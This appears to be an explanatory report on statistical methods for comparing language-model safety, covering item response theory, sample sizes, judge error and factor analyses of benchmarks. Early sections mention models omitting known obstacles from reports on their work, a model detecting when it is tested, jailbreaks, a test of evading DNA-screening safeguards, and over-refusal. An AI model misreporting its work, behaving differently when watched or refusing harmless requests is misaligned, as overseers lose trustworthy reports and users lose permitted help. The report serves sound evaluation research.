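# Can safety be placed on a common scale across different language models

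## What it means to call one model as safe as another

A language model is a computer program that writes text in response to a prompt. Its safety, as most tests define it, is its tendency to avoid harmful responses, for example by declining to explain how to build a weapon. Developers, government institutes and academic groups measure this tendency by giving a model a set of prompts and counting the safe responses. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) points out that these counts feed into leaderboards, release decisions and marketing. They are often used to claim that "model A is as safe as model B".

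In November 2026, OpenAI released two models, Astra and Sol. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the model for everyday work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the document describing how it tested the models, gives the detailed safety results, and the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) relays the highlights in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Both models performed about as well as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment evaluations, which test whether a model acts as its developer and users intend. However, they more often left known obstacles out of reports on their work. OpenAI also found that they were less resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse, and adjusted when the models refuse high-risk requests.

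Mowshowitz takes the similar scores to mean that safety is falling behind, because he expects the challenge to grow and tests to become more misleading over time. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested. His conclusion is a conjecture about behavior outside the tests, which the scores alone can't settle. Two people can therefore accept the same scores and disagree about whether the new model is as safe as the old one.

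### Three claims in one phrase

"As safe as" can carry three different claims. The weakest is that both models got the same score on a particular set of prompts under a particular scoring method. A stronger claim is that one model is not worse than the other by more than a stated margin, say one percentage point. Statisticians call this non-inferiority, and medical researchers use it to show that a cheaper or gentler treatment is not much less effective than the existing one. The strongest claim is that both models have the same position on an underlying scale of safety, so their results on other prompts from that scale should also agree.

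*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses a clinical trial to distinguish description from inference. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the usual one. Saying that the first number is larger only describes the trial. If we conclude that the treatment would also do better among other patients, we are making an inference about an estimand, the exact quantity in the world that a measured rate is used to estimate. Calling the treatment superior takes a further judgement, because side effects and cost may matter too. A report that two models have equal scores likewise only describes the test results. A claim about a margin, or about a place on an underlying scale, goes beyond the prompts in the test and needs more evidence.

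A model can be much less safe on its own than with the safeguards it is deployed with. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) from SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, describes a test that asks a model to evade the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. With OpenAI's production safeguards on, every variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused all of these requests. SecureBio then tested an early variant without the classifiers, the separate programs that watch for dangerous biology, and it refused only 2.1% of requests, where earlier pre-release models had refused 100%. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that again refused every request.

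With all safeguards on, the early and updated variants both scored 100%, because the blocks around the model produced that score in both cases. The underlying models' scores differed by almost 98 points. The equal scores may be what matters to someone who uses the protected product, but not to someone worried about an attacker who gets past the classifiers or a customer with permission to switch them off. A claim of equal safety must therefore specify whether it covers the model alone or the model together with its safeguards.

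### What the scores count

The basic unit of a safety test is the item, which consists of one prompt and the rule for scoring the response. The rule is part of the item because the same response can pass under one rule and fail under another. The judge, which applies the rule, may be a person, a simple program or another language model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analyse eight benchmarks (standard sets of items). Of these, AdvBench uses string matching (a search for set phrases in the response), HarmBench uses a language model as its judge, and Do-Not-Answer uses a classifier.

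The safe rate is the share of items on which the judge scores a model's response as safe, and the failure rate is the remaining share. An attack success rate is the share of harmful goals for which the judge finds that an attempt to get the model to comply succeeded, so its exact meaning depends on what counts as an attempt. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, report rates of this kind from 2.3% to 28.1% across 61 model configurations, each a model with particular settings for how random its output is.

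A model can reach a perfect safe rate on harmful requests by refusing everything, but it would be useless. Tests of over-refusal are meant to catch this by checking whether a model refuses harmless requests. On OR-Bench-Hard, a benchmark of harmless requests that look harmful, a model passes an item by answering. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes a Pareto improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol in handling unsafe requests safely and in avoiding needless refusals. A Pareto improvement is a gain on at least one count with no loss on any other, so recognizing one doesn't require deciding how many needless refusals are as bad as one harmful answer. That decision is necessary before calling two models equally safe when one is better at refusing harmful requests and the other is better at answering harmless ones.

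Judges make mistakes, and these matter a great deal when failure rates are low. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 score each response from 5 (a safe refusal) down to 1 (unsafe), with 0 for an invalid or missing one, and counted scores of 4 and 5 as safe. On a sample of 300 responses, its safe-or-unsafe verdicts matched those of two human raters in 93.2% to 96.6% of cases, which is good agreement by the usual standards. But suppose a model truly fails on 2% of prompts and the judge wrongly marks 4% of its safe responses as unsafe. The measured failure rate is then about 6%, most of it from the judge's errors. The gap between two models hardly changes if the judge errs equally often on both, but a judge that is harsher on one model's style of answering can create a gap where none exists or hide a real one. In December 2025, for example, a GPT-5.2 variant scored below its predecessor on a jailbreak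 test, and OpenAI traced some of the errors to the grader.

### How many prompts it takes

Even with a perfect judge, a test is only a sample. Suppose a model gives no unsafe response in 300 prompts. A model with a true failure rate of 1% would do the same about one time in twenty, since 0.99 to the power of 300 is roughly 0.049. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1%. Two models with true failure rates of 0.1% and 0.5% would both score 100% on 300 prompts about one time in six, even though the second fails five times as often as the first.

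Reports often use the phrase "no significant difference" as though it meant "the same". A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if the two models had equal failure rates, and few results from a small test would be surprising. If one model fails on 6 of 300 prompts and another fails on 12 of a separate 300, the second has failed twice as often, but a standard test gives a p-value of about 0.15, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.7 percentage points in the second model's favour to 4.7 points against it. The results are therefore consistent both with equal failure rates and with a difference that most people would care about.

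To support a claim of non-inferiority, a tester turns the burden of proof round. The starting assumption is now that the new model is worse by at least the margin, and the data have to rule this out. If both models have the true failure rate *p* and the margin is δ, the number of prompts needed for each model is roughly

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2p(1 − p) / δ²

The value 1.645 comes from a one-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.842 comes from a power of 80%, which means an 80% chance of reaching the right conclusion when the models are equal. With *p* at 2% and δ at one percentage point, *n* is about 2,400 prompts per model. With only 300 prompts per model, the test would reach that conclusion about 22% of the time. Halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts, to about 9,700. A higher failure rate also requires more prompts, about 11,000 per model for a 10% rate and a one-point margin.

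The formula assumes that each model gets its own prompts. If both models get the same prompts and tend to fail on the same ones, the comparison is more precise. With half of each model's failures in common, the figure of 2,400 falls to about 1,240. That is still more than any of the five benchmarks of harmful requests in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' analysis contains. After the removal of items that every model passed or every model failed, the smallest has 296 items and the largest 802. Zhang and colleagues collected ten responses to every prompt, which gives a more reliable estimate of how a model handles those prompts. But for conclusions about requests outside the test, ten answers to each of 300 prompts are no substitute for 3,000 different prompts.

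The margin itself has to be chosen on other grounds. If the old model fails on 2% of dangerous requests, a margin of one percentage point allows the new model to fail on up to 3%. That is a 50% increase, or up to 10,000 additional failures per million requests. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the failures are, and a margin that is acceptable for mild rudeness would be reckless for help with a biological weapon.

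### Order and distance

Suppose one model has a safe rate of 98% and another 99% on a large test with a reliable judge. The second is safer on this test, but it is harder to say how much safer, because the size of the gap depends on which items the test includes.

When OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 on StrongReject, a jailbreak test, it dropped the examples on which all its models, including the older GPT-4o, were consistently safe, because scores were otherwise close to the maximum. This is sensible if the goal is to see differences between models, but it also changes the size of the gaps between their scores. In an imaginary test of 1,000 prompts, one model fails 20 times and another fails 10 times. Removing 900 prompts that both handled safely lowers their safe rates from 98% and 99% to 80% and 90%. The gap grows from one point to ten, although neither model has changed and their order is the same.

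On an ordinal scale, only the order has meaning. Finishing places in a race are the standard example, since the gap between first and second may be a second or a minute. On an interval scale, equal distances also stand for equal differences. In degrees Celsius, for example, the step from 10 to 20 is as large as the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10 because the zero is set by convention.

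A safe rate supports quite strong statements about how often a model fails on a fixed set of items. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra through a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and reported that it received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This ratio describes flags in that simulation. It doesn't show that Astra is twice as aligned, because a different mix of tasks could change the factor of two to five or 1.1. A raw rate can at best rank models by their underlying safety.

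### Item response theory

Item response theory is a set of statistical methods from educational testing, meant to measure what underlies raw rates. It estimates the positions of models and items on the same unobserved scale and uses the distance between a model and an item to predict the model's response. The model's position is called its latent position, written θ (theta), and the item's position is called its difficulty, written *b*.

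The simplest version is the one-parameter model, also called the Rasch model:

P = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here P is the probability of a safe response, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. An item's difficulty, *b*, is the latent position θ at which a model has an even chance of responding safely. The table compares two hypothetical models, one unit apart on the scale, on four items of increasing difficulty.

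| Difficulty b | Chance of a safe response at θ = 2 | Chance of a safe response at θ = 1 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 99.75% | 99.33% | 0.4 |
| −1 | 95.3% | 88.1% | 7.2 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 50.0% | 23.1 |
| 3 | 26.9% | 11.9% | 15.0 |

The distance between the two models is the same in every row, but the gap in their safe rates ranges from less than half a point to 23 points. On 300 items like the easiest one, the safer model would fail about once and the other about twice, and a report would probably call them equally safe. On 300 items with a difficulty of 1, they would fail about 81 and 150 times.

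The ratio of the odds stays constant down the table, where the odds are the chance of a safe response divided by the chance of an unsafe one. One unit of θ multiplies the odds by about 2.72 on every item, and in this sense the Rasch model gives distances as well as order. But which distances count as equal depends on the analyst's choice to measure in log-odds. One could stretch the scale unevenly, for example by replacing every θ and every *b* with its exponential, and rewrite the formula so that it gave the same predictions. The data could not then be used to choose between the two versions, though both would put the models in the same order.

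In practice items differ in a further respect. Some separate safer from less safe models sharply, while on others the chance of a safe response rises only slowly. The two-parameter model adds a discrimination, *a*, for each item:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

Two items can have the same difficulty of 1 but discriminations of 0.5 and 2. A model at θ = 2 has a 62% probability of responding safely to the first item and an 88% probability for the second. A model at θ = 0 has probabilities of 38% and 12%. The difference between the models is therefore about 24 percentage points on the first item and 76 on the second.

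The published fits to safety data favour the two-parameter model, which lets discrimination vary between items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues rejected the assumption of equal discrimination on all eight of their benchmarks, and found that discriminations varied roughly tenfold within each one. Zhang and colleagues also chose the two-parameter model over the simpler one, using standard criteria that weigh fit against complexity.

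Under the Rasch model, two language models with the same safe rate on the same items always get the same estimate of θ. Under the two-parameter model they may not, because passing an item with high discrimination counts for more. For example, a test might have four items of difficulty 0, two with a discrimination of 0.5 and two with a discrimination of 2. If one language model passes only the two low-discrimination items and another passes only the two high-discrimination items, both have a safe rate of 50%, but the best-fitting estimates of θ are −0.86 for the first and +0.86 for the second. Estimates from only four items are very imprecise, but the weighting works the same way in a test of 500. Equal safe rates therefore don't establish that two language models have the same position on the scale, even when the prompts and scoring rules are the same.

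The weights are estimates. Calibration estimates each item's difficulty and discrimination from the responses of a group of models, and such groups are small. Tests for people can draw on thousands of test-takers, while Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had 192 models. They split these models randomly into halves, picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half, and checked the same items in the other. On AdvBench, the items kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination. Adding statistical assumptions that limit extreme values raised the figure to 68%. Part of the gap between −0.86 and +0.86 in an example like the one above could therefore be due to which models happened to be used for calibration.

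### Where zero lies

In both formulas, θ and *b* enter only through their difference, so adding 3 to every model's position and every item's difficulty changes no prediction. The two-parameter model also leaves the unit free, because doubling every θ and every *b* while halving every *a* changes no prediction either. For example, a model at θ = 1 has a 73% chance of responding safely to an item with *b* = 0 and *a* = 1. After doubling and adding 3, the model is at θ = 5, the item has *b* = 3 and *a* = 0.5, and the chance is still 73%. The analyst cannot tell from the responses which of these descriptions is right, and so has to fix the zero and the unit by convention.

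A common convention sets the scale's zero and unit by the group of models used in the calibration. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues assume that positions follow a standard normal distribution, which puts zero near the average of their models and makes one unit about the size of their typical spread. A model's value then depends on which other models are in the group. Suppose one laboratory calibrates a test on a mixed group of older models, and another uses a newer group. The newer group's average is 1.5 of the first laboratory's units higher, and its spread is half as wide. The same model could then score +1 in the first laboratory and −1 in the second. If each laboratory scored a different model at 0.5, the two models would be 1.25 of the first laboratory's units apart.

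Published values differ in the same way. In Zhang and colleagues' study, which measures language effects relative to English, the average θ across all configurations is 0.92. A model at 0.5 would be below average there and above average in a calibration centred on zero. Values from the two calibrations are therefore not, on their own, evidence that one model is safer than another or that the two are alike. Comparing the models requires something the calibrations share, such as common items or common models, and a method for linking the two scales.

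The same freedom affects margins. A margin such as "no worse by more than 0.2 units of θ" has no practical content until someone translates it into probabilities on particular items. Under the Rasch model, a drop of 0.2 in θ lowers the probability of a safe response by about five percentage points on an item where it was 50%, and by about a third of a point on an item where it was 98.5%.

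## The case for one safety scale

If language models could be placed on a single safety scale, one number per model would predict how often it responds safely to requests about weapons, fraud or any other harm the scale covers. We could fairly call two models with the same number equally safe. The scale's zero and unit would be arbitrary, but choosing them would matter no more than choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Capability scores come close to fitting a single scale. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor, an unobserved quantity that moves all the scores together, accounted for 75% of the variance across 156 models on ten standard capability benchmarks.

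Two findings support measuring the safety of different language models on a common scale. Models that refuse one kind of harmful request tend to refuse others, and item response theory can place models on the same scale even when they have answered different test items.

### Refusals that go together

Zhang and colleagues studied how refusals of different harms relate to one another, using MultiJail, a benchmark of 315 harmful prompts in ten languages that covers 18 kinds of harm. They tested 61 configurations of 16 base models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. They collected ten responses from each configuration to every prompt in each language, about 1.9 million in total. They then used factor analysis, a method for finding a small number of factors that could explain why results on different items rise and fall together.

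Factor analysis breaks the correlations between items into components, and each component's eigenvalue measures how much of the variation it captures. If every pair among ten items has a correlation of 0.4, the first eigenvalue is 1 + 9 × 0.4 = 4.6 and each of the others is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so the first is almost eight times the second. If the items instead formed two unrelated groups of five, with correlations of 0.4 within each group and zero between them, the two largest eigenvalues would both be 2.6 and their ratio would be 1.

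The ratio was 7.37 on MultiJail. Zhang and colleagues required a ratio above 3 before fitting a single scale, and they concluded that models refuse different harms mainly through a shared mechanism. But a ratio above 3 doesn't rule out a second trait. If the correlations are 0.6 inside each group of five tests and 0.4 between the groups, the ratio is 5.4 / 1.4, or about 3.9, even though the tests measure two distinct but related traits.

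They also subtracted the single scale's predictions from the responses and correlated the remainders. If resistance to weapons requests were a separate trait, for example, the remainders for different weapons prompts would still correlate. The average correlation was 0.027 within harm categories and 0.004 between them, far below the usual threshold of 0.2.

The order of harm categories, from easiest to hardest to refuse, varied more across configurations. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when there is no agreement among them, was 0.465. Requests for personal information were the easiest to refuse for almost every configuration, but the middle half of the rankings for bullying spanned ten of the 18 places. Some of this variation is probably noise, since failures are rare. The rest means that two models with the same overall position can fail to refuse different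 kinds of harmful requests.

Noise can also hide a common factor. Zhang and colleagues simulated responses that all depended on a single trait. With one response per prompt, the first component captured only 24% of the variance. With ten responses it captured 73%, and with thirty it captured more than 85%.

Suppose, for example, that models' chances of a safe response average 70%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and that each model has the same chance on two prompts. These chances correlate perfectly, but a single response can only be safe or unsafe. Its variance is 0.21, of which 0.04 comes from differences between models, so single responses to the two prompts have a correlation of 0.04 / 0.21, or about 0.19. Averaging ten responses per prompt reduces the noise variance from 0.17 to 0.017 and raises the correlation to 0.70.

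On a second benchmark, XSafety, the eigenvalue ratio was only 3.31, and Zhang and colleagues call the evidence for one factor there borderline. They collected only one response to each of 3,080 prompts from each of 53 configurations, which would have lowered the ratio even if one trait explained everything. The ratio may also be lower because XSafety is more varied, since it includes attempts to hijack a model's goal as well as plainly harmful requests. Collecting ten responses per prompt would help separate these explanations.

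The MultiJail result also has weaknesses. Configurations of the same base model, which differ only in their randomness settings, had almost identical values of θ. Refitting with one configuration per base model barely changed the ranking, so the settings matter little, but 16 models may still be too few to establish a single factor. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman et al., 2025) excluded fine-tuned and merged models from its calibration because clusters of near-duplicates can skew the fit.

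xAI's Grok models may also account for much of the first factor. Attack success rates reached 28.1% among Grok configurations but did not exceed 11.8% in any other family. A single family that is less safe than the rest on every kind of harm can produce a large first factor, even if the other families have no consistent order among themselves. Repeating the analysis without Grok would show how much of the ratio depends on it.

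Research on the internal workings of models suggests a possible mechanism for the shared factor. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) studied 11 types of refusal in three open models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each type, they computed a direction, which is the average difference in internal activity between prompts that called for refusal and harmless ones. The directions were far from identical. In one model, typical pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

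Yet adding any of the directions to a model's activity had much the same effect, which Joad and colleagues compare to turning a single control knob. This would explain why refusals of different harms are correlated within a model. But turning up the knob also led to more refusals of harmless requests, so it controls caution rather than safety as such. The experiment also does not show that different models can be ranked on a common scale of knob settings.

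### Scoring models on different items

Comparing raw safe rates is fair only when models answer the same items or equally difficult ones. Suppose one language model gets 100 items of difficulty −1 and responds safely to 88, while another gets 100 items of difficulty 1 and responds safely to 50. Their safe rates are 38 percentage points apart. Under the Rasch model, however, the first language model's estimated position is −1 + ln(88/12) and the second's is 1 + ln(50/50), so both are at about 1. This holds only if the same trait governs responses to both sets of items and their difficulties are on the same scale.

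Adaptive testing uses this property to shorten tests. A program chooses each item in light of the model's earlier responses, so that a model that has handled difficult items safely gets more difficult ones. The choice depends on an item's Fisher information, a measure of how much a response to it narrows down the model's position:

I = a²P(1 − P)

An item with discrimination *a* gives the most information, a²/4, when its difficulty equals θ. If the model passes the item 99% of the time, the item gives only about 1/25 as much. Information adds up across items, and the standard error of θ is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total. A standard error of 0.3 requires about 12 items with discrimination 2 whose difficulty equals θ, or 45 with discrimination 1. It requires more than 1,100 items with discrimination 1 if the model passes each of them 99% of the time.

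Hofmann and colleagues used this formula to build an adaptive procedure for capability tests. It starts at θ = 0, gives the model the item that is most informative at the current θ, and re-estimates θ from the response, repeating until it has given a set number of items. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) applied the procedure to six safety benchmarks, fitting a separate two-parameter model to each. Each trial held out ten language models, calibrated the items on the others, and compared the ten models' ranking on a short test with their ranking by safe rate on the whole benchmark.

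The table shows how many adaptively chosen items it took to reach a rank correlation of 0.90 with the full benchmark. The last column gives the correlation for the same number of randomly chosen items.

| Benchmark | Models | Items | Adaptive items needed | Correlation with random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 82 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 77 | 1,000 | 51 | 0.78 |
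| HarmBench | 77 | 400 | 17 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 29 | 11,435 | not reached at 3,000 | 0.97 (at 3,000) |
| SimpleSafety | 77 | 100 | 20 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (Bio) | 29 | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 |

The saving is 99.9% on AIR-Bench, although the conference abstract by Spagliardi and colleagues gives 99.7%. It is between 80% and 95% on Anthropic Red Team, SimpleSafety and WMDP. A short test with the same items for every model saved nearly as much. On HarmBench, randomly chosen items did as well as adaptively chosen ones.

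On SafetyBench, random items did better, reaching 0.97 even when scored with the fitted two-parameter model, so the problem lay in how the procedure selected items. One possible cause is that only 19 models were left to calibrate more than 11,000 items, so some items looked highly discriminating by chance and the procedure favoured them. This can't be the whole explanation, because the procedure worked on WMDP with equally few models.

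Tests this short could reproduce the ranking only if the items in a benchmark overlapped heavily, which supports a common scale within each benchmark. But a short test is not precise enough to show that two models are equally safe. Among ten models, a rank correlation of 0.90 still corresponds to a typical error of about 1.3 places. With an error that size, the test can sort models that are far apart, but neighbouring models can easily swap places.

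### Models near the ceiling

A fitted scale can also separate models whose safe rates are all close to 100%. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of the 77 models had safe rates above 95%, but Spagliardi and colleagues estimated that these models' positions on the scale ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Models with safe rates of 95.7% and 99.9% could be nearly five units apart.

On 1,000 items, those rates mean 43 failures for one model and one for the other. Chance is very unlikely to produce such a difference, so the order of the two models is clear. The size of the gap is much less certain, because the safer model's position depends on very few informative responses. If every item had a discrimination of 1, the total information would be about 41 for the model with 43 failures and 1 for the model with one failure, giving standard errors of about 0.16 and 1.

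The gap also depends on the prior, an assumption made before seeing any responses about where models tend to fall on the scale. Spagliardi and colleagues used a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose that all 1,000 items had a difficulty of −2 and a discrimination of 1. From the responses alone, the two models would be at 1.1 and 4.9, a gap of 3.8 units. Their prior would shrink the gap to 2.3, and a prior with twice the standard deviation would shrink it to 3.1. Nearly all of the change is in the safer model's estimate, because the other model has enough failures to fix its position. Some prior is necessary, since a model with no failures would otherwise have an infinite θ.

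A single error by the judge can greatly change the position of a very safe model. In the same example without a prior, a second failure would lower the safer model's position by about 0.7 units, while a forty-fourth failure would lower the other model's by only 0.02. The figures would differ for real items, which vary in difficulty and discrimination, but the separation of the safest models would still depend on the few items that some of them fail.

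A new model that is safer than every calibration model is even harder to place. Hofmann and colleagues point out that items that no calibration model passed all get the same maximum difficulty. An adaptive test soon reaches these items and cannot rank them by difficulty until someone recalibrates it with newer models.

### From one benchmark to safety in general

On every benchmark, Spagliardi and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.97 to 1.00 between θ and the raw safe rate. This supports using one in place of the other, but it is weak evidence that a benchmark measures a single trait. Their method requires every discrimination to be positive, so each extra safe response raises both θ and the safe rate. Once the items are fitted, a model's responses affect θ only through the sum of the discriminations for the items it passed. Over hundreds of items, this weighted sum will usually rank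 models much as a simple count does.

The correlations provide even less evidence about whether the six benchmarks share a scale, because each compares θ with the safe rate on the same benchmark. WMDP counts a wrong answer to a biology question as safe, since the right answer might help someone make a weapon. SafetyBench has multiple-choice questions in which a model must pick the safe option. A model that knew and understood less would tend to look safer on WMDP and less safe on SafetyBench, yet θ could correlate almost perfectly with the safe rate on each benchmark.

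Forcing different benchmarks onto one scale can hide a real decline. Hofmann and colleagues tried a joint scale for six benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Amber-6.7B became less truthful during training, but its position on the joint scale, estimated from its TruthfulQA responses, rose because the fit emphasised the TruthfulQA items that followed the general trend. They went back to a separate scale for each benchmark.

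Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested more directly whether benchmarks share a scale. For pairs of benchmarks, they withheld 20% of the responses from 53 models and predicted them using either one position per model for both benchmarks or a separate position for each benchmark. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen pass gets a higher predicted probability of passing than a randomly chosen failure. Separate positions improved the AUC by 0.012 on average for pairs about the same capability, and by 0.032 for pairs about the same safety topic, such as refusal or bias.

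An improvement of 0.032 is small on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, so a single position still captures much of what two safety benchmarks have in common. Some of the improvement may come from one benchmark discriminating more sharply than the other, rather than from separate traits. Desai and colleagues used the Rasch model, which gives all items in a joint fit the same discrimination, whereas separate fits can allow for this difference. However, by the same method, a shared position was more adequate for capability than for safety.

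Spagliardi and colleagues did not test whether safety benchmarks agree. They consider the question ill-posed because the benchmarks target different kinds of harm. They accept that safety might not be a single trait, since a model may resist direct harmful requests but be vulnerable to prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in material the model reads. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' data, models' positions on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test refusal of harmful requests, correlated at 0.89, but a single factor explained only 47% of the variance across all eight benchmarks.

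## The case for several safety scales

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues conclude that evaluators should give each model a profile of scores, one for each trait that the benchmarks can distinguish, because a single factor left so much of their data unexplained.

Two models can score the same on one safety benchmark and still behave very differently. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) compares two ways of making a model harder to misuse, called LAT and LPA. The two defended models were equally safe on HarmBench. But on 1,000 harmless requests from OR-Bench-Hard, the LAT model refused almost every one, while the LPA model refused about as often as the undefended model.

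If safety is a profile of scores on several scales, calling model A as safe as model B means that A is not worse by more than the margin on any scale. Showing this takes more evidence than showing it on one scale. Suppose a tester uses enough prompts on each of three scales to have an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority when the models are equal. If the errors on the scales are independent, the chance of showing it on all three is 0.8³, or about 51%. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 56% more prompts per scale.

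Many pairs of models will also have no overall order, because each model is better on a different scale. With three unrelated scales, one model would be ahead on all three in only a quarter of pairs. Few pairs match on every scale. Among Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' 8,911 pairs, a 40-item test could separate all but 41 on at least one benchmark. In 24 of those 41 pairs, the two models were versions or sizes of a model from the same developer.

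### Eight benchmarks, three factors

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted a separate two-parameter model to each benchmark, which gave every language model eight latent positions. They then ran a factor analysis on the 134 of their 192 language models that had a valid score for every item. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

The evidence against a single trait is that one factor reproduces the correlations between benchmarks badly, not that it explains only 47% of the variance. If every pair of benchmarks had a correlation of 0.47, one factor would also explain 47% of the variance, but it would reproduce all the correlations exactly. On RMSEA, a measure of misfit on which values below 0.06 count as a close fit, the one-factor solution scored 0.32, and no solution got below 0.06. On the CFI, which measures improvement over a baseline with no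 correlations, two factors scored 0.88 and three scored 0.97, against a usual threshold of 0.95.

Part of that improvement comes from having more adjustable parameters. Eight benchmarks have 28 correlations between them. A one-factor solution fits these with 8 adjustable loadings (the weights that connect benchmarks to factors), while a three-factor solution in effect has 21. Another check is parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than random data of the same size would produce. One version kept three factors and another kept two.

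| Factor | Benchmarks that define it | Correlation with refusal strictness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, with OR-Bench-Hard at the opposite end | – |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | 0.01 |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | 0.65 |

The names are interpretations that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose by looking at which benchmarks grouped together, and they say the names need more validation. "Truthfulness" is an awkward fit for Do-Not-Answer, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests.

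Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a high position on the refusal strictness factor isn't simply good. OR-Bench-Hard gives credit for answering harmless requests, so its correlations with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench were negative, between −0.67 and −0.77. A single tendency to refuse would produce the same pattern, so this is not evidence of two traits. Still, each benchmark alone leaves 41% to 55% of the variance in OR-Bench-Hard unexplained, so a model could do well on both kinds of request.

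### A check on individual items

The analysis of eight positions assumes that each item depends only on its own benchmark's trait. An item that rewarded both refusal and truthfulness would blur the two. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore also fitted a multidimensional model directly to 5,055 items:

P = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + … + d)

Here each language model has several latent positions, each item has a separate discrimination for each position, and *d* sets how easy the item is overall. The item values were estimated from four fifths of the models and used to predict the responses of the remaining fifth, and this was repeated until every model had been held out.

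The table shows the results, including BIC, a criterion that penalises extra parameters (lower is better). The last column converts the held-out likelihoods into the average probability (a geometric mean) that the fit gave to the observed responses.

| Dimensions | Gain in held-out log-likelihood | BIC | Average probability of the actual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 582,104 | 66.0% |
| 2 | 14,718 | 570,869 | 67.4% |
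| 3 | 6,794 | 573,025 | 68.1% |
| 4 | 2,286 | 582,976 | 68.4% |

A single dimension does clearly worse on both criteria. BIC is best at two dimensions, while held-out predictions keep improving as more are added, though by less each time. At least two dimensions are therefore well supported and a third is less certain, which is also how Fonseca Rivera and colleagues read the results. The second dimension makes little difference to predicting a single response, but over about 677,000 responses, even a gain of 1.4 percentage points in the average probability is far too big to be chance.

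### Averages that cancel out

A composite score averages several test results into one number. Whether it measures anything coherent depends on how its parts correlate. If *k* standardised scores have an average correlation of r̄, the variance of their average is

[1 + (k − 1)r̄] / k

HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard have an average correlation of −0.18, so the variance of their composite is only 0.21. Strict models score higher than permissive ones on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench but lower on OR-Bench-Hard, so the two groups have similar composites. Reversing OR-Bench-Hard, so that refusing a harmless request raises the score, changes the average correlation to 0.78 and the variance to 0.85.

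Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested how well 25 adaptively chosen items could recover each composite's ranking of models. Reversing OR-Bench-Hard raised the rank correlation from 0.79 to 0.96.

| Composite | Average correlation between parts | Recovery from 25 items |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, OR-Bench-Hard reversed | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| AdvBench, Health-ORSC | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Do-Not-Answer, TruthfulQA | 0.52 | 0.85 |
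| All eight, none reversed | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Health-ORSC, OR-Bench-Hard, TruthfulQA | −0.16 | 0.69 |
| HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, OR-Bench-Hard | −0.18 | 0.79 |

Reversing OR-Bench-Hard raised the recovery of the eight-benchmark average from 0.65 to 0.82 when 25 items were chosen at random. No item-selection method achieved as large a gain without the reversal.

A short test can reproduce a ranking with high recovery even if the ranking isn't useful. The reversed composite measures strictness, so a model that refused every request would come top. The unreversed average is closer to what most users want, but it would still rank a model that refused everything above one that handled 65% of the requests correctly on every benchmark. The model that refused everything would score 100% on HarmBench, 100% on SORRY-Bench and 0% on OR-Bench-Hard, for an average of 67%. Changing the weights could reverse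 that order, but the factor analysis can't be used to determine which weights are right.

### Safety and reasoning in one benchmark

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), applies multidimensional item response theory to 100 open-weight language models and more than 34,000 items. Ai2 combined six general reasoning benchmarks with ten from its own safety suite, without giving the program labels to distinguish them. Each run of the analysis produced two main dimensions, which Ai2 identified as safety and general reasoning.

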